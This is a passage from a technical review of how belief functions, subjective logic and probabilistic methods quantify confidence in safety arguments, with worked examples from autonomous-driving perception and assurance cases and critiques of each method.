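Such beliefs can turn out to be too high. *A New Method for Multinomial Inference using Dempster-Shafer Theory* (2024) calls Dempster's method perhaps the best available for success-or-failure data, because its intervals for p contain the true value about as often as they should. But its belief in the next success is only slightly below the observed success rate, so in large samples it exceeds the true rate almost half the time. Zhang and Liu also warn that Dempster–Shafer probabilities may lack the frequency properties that users want. Denœux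 therefore builds belief functions from confidence intervals, so that belief stays at or below the true probability in, say, 95% of repeated samples. After 300 successes in 300 trials, his approach gives a belief of 0.987 in the next success, instead of the 0.9967 from Dempster's method, and leaves almost four times as much mass uncommitted.

All these formulas assume independent trials and a constant p. The uncommitted mass of 1/(n + 1) measures only the shortage of trials, so an assessor has to account for doubts about the test itself separately, for instance by discounting.

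### Zadeh's example

The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh criticised the step in Dempster's rule that removes the conflict and scales up the rest. In one version of his example, two doctors examine a patient who has meningitis, concussion or a tumour. The first gives 0.9 to meningitis and 0.1 to a tumour. The second gives 0.9 to concussion and 0.1 to a tumour. The tumour is the only diagnosis that neither doctor rules out, and multiplying the two values for it gives 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.01. The other 0.99 is conflict. The rule removes it and divides the remaining 0.01 by itself, which gives the tumour a belief of 1, although both doctors thought it unlikely.

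*An introduction to DSmT* (2009), which presents a rival theory, points out that the answer stays the same however small the two masses for the tumour are. Even if each doctor gave the tumour one chance in a million, the rule would still make it certain.

One response is to change the rule. Ronald Yager's rule moves the conflict to the uncommitted mass, which gives 0.01 for the tumour and 0.99 for "any of the three", as *DSmT* reports. Didier Dubois and Henri Prade assign each contradictory product to the diagnoses involved in it, so "meningitis or concussion" gets 0.81, each of the other two pairs gets 0.09, and the tumour alone gets 0.01. Smets leaves the conflict where it is and does not rescale the other masses. *General combination rules for qualitative and quantitative beliefs* (2009) explains that he allowed for an open world, in which the true answer may be missing from the list.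 A large conflict could then mean that the patient has a fourth illness.

These rules give more reasonable results here, but they can create other problems. Under Yager's rule, the result can depend on the order in which the assessor combines the sources, which would be hard to defend in a safety argument. In the earlier example, two sources supported a safety claim with 0.8 and 0.7, and a third supported its denial with 0.5. If the assessor combines the 0.8 with the denial first and adds the 0.7 last, belief in the claim is 0.75. If the assessor combines the two supporting sources first, it is 0.47. Dempster's rule gives 0.89 in either order.

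Another response is to keep Dempster's rule and question the inputs. The first doctor ruled out concussion by giving it no mass, and the second did the same for meningitis. If both are right, only the tumour is left. A Bayesian who multiplied the same numbers as likelihoods would reach the same conclusion, so the problem is not specific to belief functions. Few doctors are infallible, and even slight doubt about their reliability changes the result. If each doctor is reliable with probability 0.99, discounting lowers the belief in a tumour from 1 to 0.40. If that probability is 0.9, the belief falls to 0.13, and meningitis and concussion get 0.41 each.

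*Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* rejects this defence, arguing that discounting does not fix the rule if the conflict remains high, and that there is no theoretical way to decide in advance when to trust the result. *DSmT* adds that a defence by Rolf Haenni solved a modified version of the example and did not resolve the original. Yager and Liu took the opposite view and left Zadeh's paper out of their collection because they judged that it rested on a misunderstanding of basic concepts.

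The defence of the rule seems stronger to the extent that experts who assign a mass of zero really mean "impossible". But the example shows that the result can depend heavily on whether an expert wrote 0 or 0.01, a distinction that people rarely make carefully and that no rule can recover afterwards. For a safety argument, a high K is a reason to find out why the sources disagree before using any combined number.

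### What a degree of belief means

Bayesians can also distinguish the two assessors who both said 0.5. A full prior distribution records that one new study would change the first assessor's probability a great deal and the second's hardly at all. But many Bayesians reject the idea that a rational person can do without a probability altogether. Shafer quotes the statistician John Pratt, who wrote in 1986 that decisions in conflict with the Bayesian theory were "incoherent, 'irrational,' or whatever you want to call it".

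A more specific objection concerns base rates. Suppose an automatic checker works with probability 0.8 and, when broken, reports every system as safe. If it reports that a certain system is safe, the witness comparison gives a belief of 0.8 that the system is safe, with 0.2 uncommitted. But a Bayesian would ask how many systems of this kind are safe. If only 100 in 10,000 are, the checker will report all 100 as safe, along with a fifth of the 9,900 unsafe ones, or 1,980. The probability that the system is safe is then 100/2,080, or about 0.05.

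Belief functions can take this into account by treating the base rate as another source, with masses of 0.01 for the claim and 0.99 for its denial. Dempster's rule combines it with the checker's report to give the same 0.05. Dempster wrote in 1966 that adding a prior in this way leads to the standard Bayesian answer. The two methods differ only when nobody knows the base rate. A Bayesian then has to choose one, while a user of belief functions leaves it out and reports 0.8.

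That 0.8 can be read as the probability that the evidence proves the claim, a popular interpretation that Yager and Liu describe, citing Pearl (1990). Here, the checker's report proves the claim if the checker works. The claim itself could be far less than 80% likely to be true, depending on the true base rate. Denœux notes that reading belief as a lower bound on a range of possible probabilities is incompatible with Dempster's rule. People who have to approve a system want to know how likely it is to be safe, so they should be wary of a high belief if they have any evidence that similar systems usually fail.

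### Betting and imprecise probability

Bayesians often define a probability as the price at which someone would either buy or sell a bet. Belief cannot serve as such a price. Suppose an assessor has a belief of 0.4 in a claim and 0.2 in its denial, with 0.4 uncommitted. If she charges £40 for a ticket that pays £100 if the claim is true, and £20 for one that pays £100 if it is false, she collects £60 for the pair and has to pay out £100 whatever happens.

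Dempster's 2010 answer is that a belief sets the price for only one side of a bet. A person with belief p may offer 100p to win 100, but should not let the opponent choose the side. The assessor would then buy the first ticket for up to £40 but sell it for no less than £80, its plausibility times £100. At these prices, nobody can use the two tickets to guarantee her a loss. The gap between her buying and selling prices shows how much her evidence leaves open.

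Shafer considers one-sided betting rates the basis of a different theory, not the meaning of belief functions. Peter Williams and later Peter Walley developed that theory, which Walley called imprecise probability. In it, the assessor keeps a set of probability distributions instead of assigning masses, updates each distribution with Bayes' rule, and reports the lowest and highest results. In the checker example, an assessor who thinks the base rate is between 0.3 and 0.7 would conclude that the system is safe with a probability between 0.68 and 0.92. This conclusion is right if the true base rate is in the assumed range and the model of the checker is right.

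This answers the Bayesian objections better than Dempster's rule does, but the assessor must already know something about the base rate. If the base rate could be anything from 0 to 1, the result also ranges from 0 to 1, and the assessor learns nothing from the checker's report. Dempster's rule gives a belief of 0.8 from the same ignorance, but only by assuming that the report is no reason to reconsider whether the checker works. Like Walley's approach, conservative Bayesian inference uses a set of priors.

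For decisions such as whether to release the system, Smets proposed converting masses into probabilities by sharing the uncommitted mass equally between the possibilities. Complete ignorance then becomes a probability of 0.5 again, but the masses still show that this figure comes from a lack of evidence. A regulator could instead require a minimum belief, so that missing evidence counts against release.

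For repeated trials, the theories can lead to the same numbers. Walley's model considers a family of priors whose strength s is roughly the number of trials they are worth. The lower and upper probabilities of a success are

r/(n + s) and (r + s)/(n + s)

These are Dempster's bounds when s = 1. When s = 2, the gap between the upper and lower bounds is 2/(n + 2), which is the uncommitted share that Herd and colleagues calculated for each driving situation using the "opinions" of subjective logic.

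## Subjective logic applied to test counts and field data

Subjective logic dates from 1997 and builds on belief functions. It provides a simple formula for turning test counts into belief masses and rules for updating those masses as data arrive from the road. Researchers at the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems in Munich have applied it to a traffic-sign classifier and a traffic-cone detector. The formula is easy to misread because it gives a belief about the next result, whereas a safety claim usually concerns a rate.

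### What an opinion contains

An opinion, as Jøsang (2007), in *Cumulative and Averaging Fission of Beliefs*, defines it, consists of four numbers about one proposition. Belief b, disbelief d and uncommitted mass u are the three masses of the previous section, so they add up to one. The fourth number is the base rate a, the probability that the assessor would give the proposition without any evidence. It decides how much of the uncommitted mass counts in favour when someone needs a single probability:

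expected probability = b + a × u

In Jøsang's example, b is 0.4, d is 0.1, u is 0.5 and a is 0.6, so the expected probability is 0.7.

After r successes and s failures, the masses are

b = r/(r + s + W)

d = s/(r + s + W)

u = W/(r + s + W)

W is the prior weight, usually 2 when there are two possible outcomes. The higher W is, the more observations are needed to reduce the uncommitted mass to a given level. Belief and belief plus uncommitted mass are again Walley's lower and upper bounds, with W as the strength of the prior. For the pedestrian detector with 300 encounters and no misses, belief is 0.9934, disbelief is 0 and the uncommitted mass is 0.0066.

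Each opinion also corresponds to a Beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each success probability between 0 and 1 is. Its two parameters are

α = r + aW

β = s + (1 − a)W

With W = 2 and a = 0.5, this is the uniform-prior posterior from the previous section. Three successes in four trials and 199 in 298 both give an expected success probability of 0.667. But the first record has an uncommitted mass of 0.333 and a 95% interval from 0.28 to 0.95, while the second has an uncommitted mass of 0.007 and an interval from 0.61 to 0.72.

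Dezert, Tchamova and colleagues (2014), in *Can we trust subjective logic for information fusion?*, object that much of subjective logic is the older theory of belief functions under new names, since belief and plausibility already determine b, d and u. They also dispute that any single figure should be called the "expected probability". For b = 0.1, d = 0.4 and u = 0.5, a base rate of one half gives 0.35, a base rate of one third gives 0.27, and other conversions are possible. The choice matters most when evidence is scarce. After thousands of trials, the base rate hardly affects the expected probability, although it can still determine the answer to a question about very rare failures.

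### Adding up independent evidence

Suppose that one team records 8 successes and 2 failures and another records 18 successes and no failures. Cumulative fusion combines their opinions A and B:

b = (b_A × u_B + b_B × u_A) / (u_A + u_B − u_A × u_B)

u = (u_A × u_B) / (u_A + u_B − u_A × u_B)

The first team's belief is 0.667 with 0.167 uncommitted, and the second's is 0.9 with 0.1 uncommitted. The formulas combine these into a belief of 0.867 with 0.067 uncommitted, the same as 26 successes and 2 failures would give. So for test counts with the same W, the rule adds the counts, and Jøsang notes that it is equivalent to a Bayesian update.

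Adding the counts makes sense only if the teams did not count the same trials. For sources that assessed the same evidence, Jøsang provides averaging fusion, which averages the counts instead. If the team and the consultant each report a belief of 0.8 from the same test set, averaging fusion gives 0.8, whereas cumulative fusion would give 0.89.

Averaging opinions two at a time also makes the result depend on the order. Suppose three analysts read the same log, and two find nothing relevant while the third counts 12 successes. If they average the two empty results first and then average in the third, belief is 0.75. If they start with the third analyst's result and one of the empty ones, it is 0.60. Averaging all three at once gives 0.67. *Multi-Source Fusion Operations in Subjective Logic* (2018) notes that several fusion rules have this defect, and gives formulas for two of them that combine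 all the sources at once.

*Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) treats two opinions as independent if their sources of evidence do not overlap. This condition is weak because two test campaigns in the same simulator may share no data but still share the simulator's flaws. *Subjective Logic Encodings* (2025) uses cumulative fusion to combine several people's labels for the same example, and notes that the uncommitted mass approaches zero as opinions accumulate. If all the labellers overlook the same pedestrian, fusing their opinions therefore gives near certainty about a wrong label.

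Cumulative fusion also hides disagreement, as Dempster's rule does when an assessor leaves out the conflict K. If one team sees 198 successes in 198 trials and another sees 198 failures in 198, they are almost certainly testing different things, but their combined opinion is the same as one from 396 trials of a single system that succeeded half the time.

### Discounting a classifier's test score

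How much a test score can be trusted depends partly on information the score does not include. In *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, Herd and Burton (2024) therefore separate primary evidence, such as a measured detection rate, from secondary evidence about the model, the data and the task description. They express both as opinions and use the secondary evidence to discount the primary evidence.

Herd and Burton's example is a neural network trained on the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, which contains 43 kinds of sign. They focus on the sign for a construction site, where an automated car on a motorway has to hand control back to its driver. The network recognised 470 of the 480 construction signs in the test set, so its recall, the share of the signs present that it finds, is 98%. The counts give a belief of 0.975, a disbelief of 0.021 and an uncommitted mass of 0.004. Under the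 matching Beta distribution, the recall lies between 96.2% and 98.9% with 95% probability. Herd and Burton give a wider range, from 95.6% to 99.1%, which they label 95% but which fits a 99% interval.

Next they consider calibration, meaning how well the probabilities a network gives its answers match how often it is right. They use the squared errors of those probabilities to calculate a belief of 0.995 that the network is well calibrated. They then use this opinion to discount their opinion about recall, as an assessor would discount an unreliable source.

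This small correction more than doubles the uncommitted mass, to about 0.009. In the Beta mapping, more uncommitted mass means less data, so the opinion now resembles a test with about 220 signs instead of 480. Herd and Burton report a lower limit of 94% and recommend assuming a recall no higher than that. With a true 95% interval, the lower limit would be about 95%.

In the last step, they vary the data coverage, the share of all combinations of conditions (such as fog on a wet road in the evening) that the data set contains. The lower limit is 91% at 99% coverage and 70% at 90% coverage.

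Herd and Burton conclude that single-figure metrics tend to overstate performance. Their calculation would lead to this conclusion for any classifier, because discounting can only reduce belief and a lower limit always lies below the estimate. They did not test the network on new roads to see whether its recall was lower, and they accept that empirical work still has to establish how well their distributions capture the statistical uncertainty. The calibration step is the least convincing, because the figures 470 and 10 count what the network did with labelled images and stay the same however badly its stated probabilities match its success rate.

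Incomplete coverage is a better reason for doubt, but here the Beta mapping distorts the result. If the missing 10% of combinations also make up 10% of the encounters with construction signs, and the network finds 98% of the signs in the other encounters, its overall recall lies between 88% and 98%. The discounted opinion nearly matches this range, with a belief of 0.87 and a plausibility of 0.98. The Beta interval runs from 70% to almost 100%, because the mapping treats the gap in coverage as if the test had included only 17 signs. When uncommitted mass comes from doubt about the test rather than too few trials, belief and plausibility are safer to report than the Beta interval.

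### A cone detector that gathers evidence as it drives

A safety argument can also lose support after release, for instance when road layouts change. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, addresses this with safety performance indicators. Each indicator compares a measurement with a threshold and is tied to a specific claim in the safety case, so crossing the threshold is evidence that the claim is false. Lagging indicators count outcomes such as accidents or interventions by a human driver. Leading indicators, such as a rise in low-confidence outputs from a classifier, give earlier warning.

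Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, connect a leading indicator to an argument about a neural network that finds traffic cones. The network is part of a driving function that recognises construction zones on highways. In tests before deployment it detected 2,334 cones and missed 106, a recall of 95.66%. The formulas give

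belief 0.956, disbelief 0.043, uncommitted mass 0.0008

The researchers then increase the uncommitted mass by judgement, because the counts do not reflect doubts about the quality of the data set.

The size of that adjustment determines how much field data can change the opinion. Without it, ten successful frames from the road would raise the belief only from 0.9558 to 0.9560. If an engineer raised the uncommitted mass to 0.2, the opinion would carry the weight of only eight observations, and the same ten frames would outweigh the entire test.

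The monitor evaluates the indicator over windows of ten video frames. For each frame, it calculates the fraction of cones within a certain distance that were missed. A frame counts as a violation if this fraction is at least one half, and as a success otherwise. The monitor uses the two counts to compute an opinion on whether the indicator holds. A window without violations gives a belief of 0.83 with 0.17 uncommitted, and a window with one violation gives a belief of 0.75 and a disbelief of 0.08.

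### Rewarding quiet periods and penalising violations

Herd, Heinemann and colleagues want confidence to rise slowly during periods without violations and fall immediately when a violation occurs. Cumulative fusion builds confidence slowly but does not reduce it immediately, because a window with nine successes and one violation still contains mostly positive evidence. They therefore follow fusion with a second operation that treats the violation as a challenge to the claim.

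This operation comes from *Integrating Defeaters into Subjective Logic-Based Quantitative Assurance Arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2025). A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence. In an argument without numbers, a defeater either refutes its target or leaves it unchanged, but an operator on opinions can weaken the target by degrees. One such operator, the skeptical challenger, is for doubts that make a claim less certain, such as the discovery that some test labels are unreliable. The other, the refuting challenger, is for evidence against the claim. In the cone study, it moves mass from belief to disbelief and leaves the uncommitted mass unchanged.

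The complete update is

new claim opinion = (not SPI) ⊠ (old claim opinion ⊕ SPI)

SPI is the opinion that the indicator holds, and "not SPI" is the same opinion with belief and disbelief swapped. The symbol ⊕ is cumulative fusion and ⊠ is the refuting challenger. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues describe the penalty as proportional to the belief in a violation. In the next table, the share of belief moved is assumed to equal the belief in a violation, which is one twelfth for one violation in ten frames.

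| Claim opinion | Belief | Disbelief | Uncommitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the window | 0.80 | 0 | 0.20 |
| After ten successes | 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 |
| After nine successes and one violation, fusion only | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| After nine successes and one violation, with the penalty | 0.78 | 0.12 | 0.10 |

Fusion alone would have raised the belief from 0.80 to 0.85 in spite of the violation. The penalty brings it down to 0.78.

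If the claim instead starts with a belief of 0.4 and 0.6 uncommitted, the same window raises the belief to 0.71, because the nine successes add more than the penalty removes. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues write that violations cannot increase belief in the claim. On this reading of the penalty, that is true of the second step but not of the whole update.

### What the simulation showed

Herd, Heinemann and colleagues ran the detector in the driving simulator CARLA. In one scene it missed several cones, probably because other cones partly hid them. Belief in the indicator fell, followed by belief in the claim, and both then recovered slowly. By the end of the scene, the claim had less uncommitted mass than at the start, but also less belief. The researchers then compared three more stretches of driving. In the first, accumulating violations turned uncommitted mass into disbelief. The second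 had no violations, so belief grew. The third, a short night drive, ended with much of the mass still uncommitted, which they take as a reason to collect more data in those conditions.

All of this follows from the formulas, so the runs confirm that the method behaves as its designers intended. They do not test whether a drop in belief predicts later misses, or whether the method warns engineers sooner than a plain count of violations would. The simulator also supplies the true position of every cone, while a car on a real road would need another way to detect that it had missed one.

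The indicator counts a frame with no cones as a success, so belief in the cone detector grows while the car drives along an empty road. A detector that missed 40% of the cones in every frame would never cause a violation, although the test before deployment had suggested a miss rate of 4%. Neighbouring frames usually show the same cones, yet the formulas count them as separate trials. The researchers assume that the windows are independent and leave the correlation between them to future work.

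### The cost of departing from Bayes' rule

If the failure rate is constant and the trials are independent, the result of Bayes' rule depends only on the totals, not on when the violations occurred. The penalty makes the order matter, since later successes can gradually make up for an early violation but not for one in the last window. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues chose this because they value a prompt reaction to danger more than agreement with Bayes' rule.

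Any steady rate of violations, however low, eventually drives belief towards zero. Suppose that exactly one frame in 1,000 violates the threshold. Under the same assumption about the penalty, each violation turns a twelfth of the belief into disbelief. The 999 successes between violations restore less and less belief, because they are a shrinking fraction of all the frames that the opinion represents. After a million frames, or about 28 hours at ten frames a second, belief is down to about 0.01, whereas simple counting would put it at 0.999.

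The researchers suggest giving old evidence less weight when an indicator has no fresh data. Doing this continuously would stop the slide, because recent successes would keep their influence, but the updated opinion would still work better as an alarm than as an estimate. Fleet operators can use it to decide when to add human oversight, and engineers can use it to decide when to retrain the detector. The researchers recommend waiting until a drop has lasted for a set period before making either decision. A safety argument that depends on a failure rate also needs the raw counts.

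### Belief in the next success is not belief in a rate

Suppose that a system handles a million independent demands without a failure. The formulas give a belief of 0.999998, no disbelief and an uncommitted mass of 0.000002. This is an opinion about the next demand, and it stays the same whatever failure rate the developers want to claim. The Beta distribution behind it gives a different posterior confidence for each claim:

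| Claim about the failure probability per demand | Posterior confidence |
|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100,000 | 99.995% |
| Below 1 in a million | 63% |
| Below 1 in 10 million | 9.5% |
| Below 1 in 100 million | 1.0% |

For the last claim, the calculation is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁸)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰¹, or about 0.01. The same evidence therefore supports near certainty that the next demand will succeed and 99% confidence that the claimed rate is false. As in the example with 300 encounters, that 99% comes from the uniform prior, and Dempster's method would leave it uncommitted. The method would still give a belief of only 0.01 in the claim, compared with 0.999998 in the success of the next demand.

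The usual measures of confidence in subjective logic do not show that the uncommitted mass is too large for the claim. Herd and colleagues distinguish first-order confidence, which is high when little mass is uncommitted, from second-order confidence, which is high when the Beta distribution is narrow. Both are extremely high here, even though the uncommitted mass of 0.000002 is 200 times the failure probability of 0.00000001 that the claim allows.

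For a record without failures and W = 2, the uncommitted mass after n demands is about 2/n, and by the rule of three the 95% upper bound on the failure probability is 3/n. Multiplying the uncommitted mass by 1.5 therefore gives the bound, which is a quick way to check such a record against a claim. Supporting a claim of "below 1 in 100 million" would take 300 million demands without a failure, which would reduce the uncommitted mass to about 0.0000000067.

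The cone study confuses the chance of detecting a cone with confidence in a safety claim. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues point out that safety claims are usually either true or false, but then use the counts of detected and missed cones as their opinion about a claim on the model's performance. Before they add doubt about the data, the belief of 0.956 describes the chance of detecting the next cone. Confidence in the claim depends on the recall it requires. With a uniform prior, the test gives about 93% confidence that the recall is at least 95%, about 18% that it is at least 96%, and less than 0.1% that it is at least 97%. In *CUBICS*, Herd and colleagues similarly label the two sides of an opinion "safe" and "unsafe" and fill them with counts of successes and failures. A belief of 0.65 there means that the detector finds about 65% of people, not that there is 65% confidence that it is safe.

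An engineer might try to close the gap by setting the base rate of success to 0.99999999, on the grounds that failures of such systems are known to be rare. With W = 2, this prior has the weight of only two observations, but before any testing the corresponding Beta distribution assigns a probability of more than 99.9999% to the failure probability being below 1 in 100 million. The choice of base rate therefore decides the claim, and the million demands are irrelevant.

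Stating the prior knowledge as a separate claim with its own evidence is more honest. Bloomfield and Rushby use this approach in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* to explain the certification of passenger aircraft. Tests alone cannot support the required failure rates, but assessors start with confidence that the system contains no critical faults, or very few. Suppose an assessor is 95% sure there are none. In the worst case, a faulty version would fail only slightly more often than once in 100 million demands, so it would almost certainly have passed the same test. The million successes then raise the assessor's confidence in the claim from 95% to 95.05%.

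## Combining confidence across a whole safety argument

In the aircraft example, the assessor combined one claim about faults with one test record. A complete safety argument has many claims that depend on one another, and the assessor has to work out how much confidence the evidence at the bottom gives in the claim at the top. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, distinguish this confidence from a failure rate. A claim can include a failure probability, such as "fewer than one failure in 1,000 demands". Confidence is the assessor's probability that the claim is true, and it also applies to claims that contain no numbers.

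### Many small doubts

Suppose a top claim is true only if ten independent premises are all true. If the assessor is 95% confident in each premise, confidence in the top claim is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. With 99% confidence in each premise, it is about 90%. Reaching 99% confidence in the top claim requires about 99.9% confidence in each premise.

If the assessor doesn't know how the premises are related, they can add up the doubts instead, where doubt is one minus confidence. Ten premises with a doubt of 0.05 each have a total doubt of 0.50, so confidence in the top claim is at least 0.50. It can be as high as 0.95 if the premises are always true or false together.

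Some doubt arises before the assessor combines any claims, because the assessor must first infer what a measurement means for safety. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, engineers read in a report that tests reached a specified coverage of a program's code, and they infer that the program contains no unreachable code. This inference may depend on a side-claim, for instance that the testers measured coverage on the executable program rather than its source text. Confidence in the conclusion is the probability that it follows from the measurement, multiplied by confidence in the side-claim. If these are 0.95 and 0.98, the result is about 0.93.

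*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies the product method to a safety case about the misuse of an AI model for cyberattacks. The calculation assumes that each claim follows logically from its sub-claims and side-claim together. Bloomfield and Rushby recommended both the product and the sum of doubts in earlier work, but by December 2025 they no longer recommended them for general use. They found that both methods always give very low confidence in the top claim and largely ignore the structure of the argument. With the product method, for example, ten premises at 0.95 give 0.60 whether they support the top claim directly or through intermediate goals.

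Their new method combines confidence differently depending on why a claim has several sub-claims. Testing and static analysis (automatic inspection of code without running it) may address the same concerns about a program. If each eliminates 90% of an assessor's concerns, together they eliminate at least 90%, and 99% if their blind spots are independent. The product method would give 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so adding the second check would lower confidence.

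### Belief in premises and in inferences

A single probability does not show whether doubt comes from evidence against a claim or from too little evidence. Belief functions represent the two separately. In *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* (2015), Guiochet, Do Hoang and Kaâniche, at the LAAS laboratory in Toulouse, defined confidence with belief functions but still calculated it with a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables linked by conditional probabilities. In *Safety Case Confidence Propagation Based on Dempster-Shafer theory* (2019), Wang, Guiochet and colleagues used Dempster's rule to derive formulas for arguments with any number of premises.

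Idmessaoud and colleagues refined the method by writing the connections as logical rules, such as "if the premise is true, the conclusion is true" and "if the premise is false, the conclusion is false". An expert may firmly believe one rule and doubt the other, so each rule has its own belief mass, separate from the masses for the premise.

Let b and d be the belief and disbelief in a premise, s the belief in a rule that leads to the conclusion, and t the belief in a rule that leads to its denial. If all these judgements are independent, Dempster's rule gives the following results for a conclusion with a single premise:

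belief = b × s

disbelief = d × t

In conjunctive support, the conclusion requires both premises:

belief = s × b₁ × b₂

disbelief = 1 − (1 − d₁t₁)(1 − d₂t₂)

In disjunctive support, either premise is enough:

belief = 1 − (1 − b₁s₁)(1 − b₂s₂)

disbelief = t × d₁ × d₂

Suppose the pedestrian detector is acceptably safe (G1) if it misses few enough pedestrians (G2) and gives few enough false reports (G3). A simulator test and a track test each independently support G2, and the assessor is certain of all the rules that lead from a failed premise to a failed conclusion.

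| Element | Belief | Disbelief | Belief in the rule to the next goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator test succeeded | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| Track test succeeded | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| G3 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.90, jointly with G2 |

The simulator test contributes 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72 to the belief in G2, and the track test contributes 0.60. Belief in G2 is therefore 1 − 0.28 × 0.40 ≈ 0.89, with a disbelief of 0.005. Combining this with G3 gives a belief in G1 of 0.76, a disbelief of 0.02 and an uncommitted mass of 0.22. Certainty that both tests succeeded would raise the belief in G1 only to 0.81. A proof that G2 and G3 together imply G1 would raise it to 0.84, so the team would gain more from strengthening that inference.

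Mixed support applies when each premise gives some reason to accept the conclusion and both together give more. Suppose belief in each premise is 0.9, belief in the rule that leads from either premise alone to the conclusion is 0.5, and belief in a separate rule that requires both premises is 0.8. Belief in the conclusion is then 0.86, compared with 0.65 if only the joint rule counted. Unlike the other two patterns, this one can produce a contradiction. If one premise is true and the other false, one rule may lead to the conclusion and another to its denial, so the assessor should report the conflict along with the result.

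### From an expert's answer to a number

Few experts can say directly that their belief in a premise is 0.8 and their disbelief is 0.1. *Confidence Assessment Framework for Safety Arguments* therefore has experts give their decision on each lowest-level claim and their confidence in that decision. A formula converts these two answers into belief masses.

The formula used to convert an expert's answers into belief and disbelief affects the result. Suppose an expert's decision corresponds to 0.75 on a scale from "reject" to "accept", and the expert's confidence in it to 0.5. One possible conversion commits half of the mass and divides it in proportion to the decision, which gives a belief of 0.375 and a disbelief of 0.125. Another treats 0.75 as the probability that results from sharing the uncommitted mass equally, as Smets proposed, which gives a belief of 0.5 and a disbelief of zero. If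 the decision were 0.8 with the same confidence, this second conversion would require a disbelief of −0.05, so the formula would have to exclude some combinations of answers. *Quantifying confidence of safety cases with belief functions* and Idmessaoud and colleagues' later paper both revise how the method elicits expert opinions.

The railway standard EN 50129 requires a safety case for safety-related electronic signalling systems. It recommends development techniques for each safety integrity level but does not explain how these techniques achieve the high-level safety objectives. In *Modelling Confidence in Railway Safety Case*, Wang, Guiochet and colleagues (2018) drew this missing argument in GSN, then surveyed safety experts to estimate its confidence parameters. They used the results to produce guidance on applying the method, with a train's wheel slide protection system as the example.

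The survey converted experts' belief in the recommended techniques into values for the formulas. Wang and colleagues explain that the recommendations also came from experts' belief that the techniques work. High values would therefore show that experts agree with the standard, but not that the techniques prevent accidents. Showing that the techniques prevent accidents would require failure records from comparable systems built with and without them.

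Collecting more opinions does not remove this problem if the experts share the same training and experience. In *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, Rae and Alexander point out that using experts, combining several opinions and following a formal elicitation technique all increase subjective confidence in a safety analysis, and they ask whether that increase is justified.

### Grades instead of numbers

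Numbers can make an expert's answer look more precise than it was. *A qualitative counterpart of belief functions with application to uncertainty propagation* argues that such numbers are often a naive encoding of qualitative opinions. Idmessaoud and colleagues therefore keep the answers as grades and use qualitative capacities, which play the role of belief functions on an ordered scale such as "none, low, moderate, high, certain".

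On a qualitative scale, "high" is above "moderate" by an unspecified amount, so adding or multiplying grades would be meaningless. A qualitative calculation uses the higher of two grades in place of a sum and the lower in place of a product. A conclusion that requires all its premises gets the lowest grade among the premises and the rule that connects them to it. When any one premise is enough, the assessor takes the lower of the grades for each premise and its rule, then gives the conclusion the highest of these results.

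The results no longer depend on whether "high" stands for 0.8 or 0.95. However, the method cannot show how small doubts accumulate. Ten or even a hundred premises graded "high", connected by a rule that is certain, support a conclusion graded "high", so a long argument looks as strong as a short one. Similarly, two independent tests that each give moderate support give only moderate support together. Grades are still useful for finding the weakest point in an argument.

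### Safety contracts

Subjective logic keeps the numbers and adds a base rate. Herd, Zacchi and Burton (2024), in *A Deductive Approach to Safety Assurance*, applied it to the safety contract, an idea that Burton and four other researchers introduced in 2019. Under such a contract, a system must satisfy a guarantee whenever certain assumptions hold. Herd and colleagues divide the argument for the guarantee into a sufficiency claim, that the system satisfies the guarantee when the assumptions hold, and a resilience claim, that it still does so when they fail. In ordinary probability, these combine as

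P(guarantee) = P(assumptions hold) × P(guarantee if they hold) + P(assumptions fail) × P(guarantee if they fail)

Conditional deduction is the equivalent operation on opinions.

Herd and colleagues use the example of a neural network that must not miss construction signs. In a test, it recognised 500 signs and missed 10. They assume that the camera works correctly and that the weather is within the specification. They had no measurements for these assumptions, so they mapped the verbal judgement "very likely true with high confidence" to an opinion. They left the opinion about resilience completely uncommitted because they had no information about it.

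| Claim | Belief | Disbelief | Uncommitted | Expected probability | Lower limit, 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumptions hold | 0.874 | 0.051 | 0.075 | 0.911 | 0.78 |
| Sufficiency | 0.977 | 0.02 | 0.004 | 0.979 | 0.964 |
| Resilience | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.025 |
| Safety requirements met | 0.89 | 0.018 | 0.092 | 0.98 | 0.896 |

The belief of 0.89 in the last row is the expected probability of the assumptions multiplied by the belief in sufficiency (0.911 × 0.977). It therefore counts half of the uncommitted mass on the assumptions in favour of the top claim. The belief-function formula b × s uses only the belief in the assumptions, 0.874, and gives 0.85.

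The expected probability of 0.98 is harder to defend. If resilience has a probability of 0.5, as in the table, the formula gives 0.911 × 0.979 + 0.089 × 0.5, or 0.94. To get 0.98, the base rate of the top claim must be about 0.98, which in effect assumes that the network recognises signs about as reliably with a faulty camera as with a working one. If the system always failed whenever the assumptions failed, the expected probability would be 0.89. Doubt about the top claim therefore ranges from 2% to 11%, depending on how the assessor fills in the missing information about resilience.

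Like the cone study, the example uses a success rate as confidence in a claim. The sufficiency claim is that the network classifies every construction sign image correctly, but it missed ten, so the claim is false.

### When a premise is false

Assessors usually find it much harder to estimate how probable a claim is when any of its supporting premises is false than when all of them are true. Nešić, Nyberg and Gallina (2021), in *A probabilistic model of belief in safety cases*, consider the probabilities for false premises difficult at best, and usually impossible, to estimate reliably. The number of these probabilities also grows quickly with the number of premises. Ten premises can be true or false in 1,024 combinations, all but one of which include a false premise.

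Nešić and colleagues therefore calculate only a lower limit, which gives no credit for cases where a premise is false:

P(conclusion) ≥ P(all premises true) × P(conclusion if all are true)

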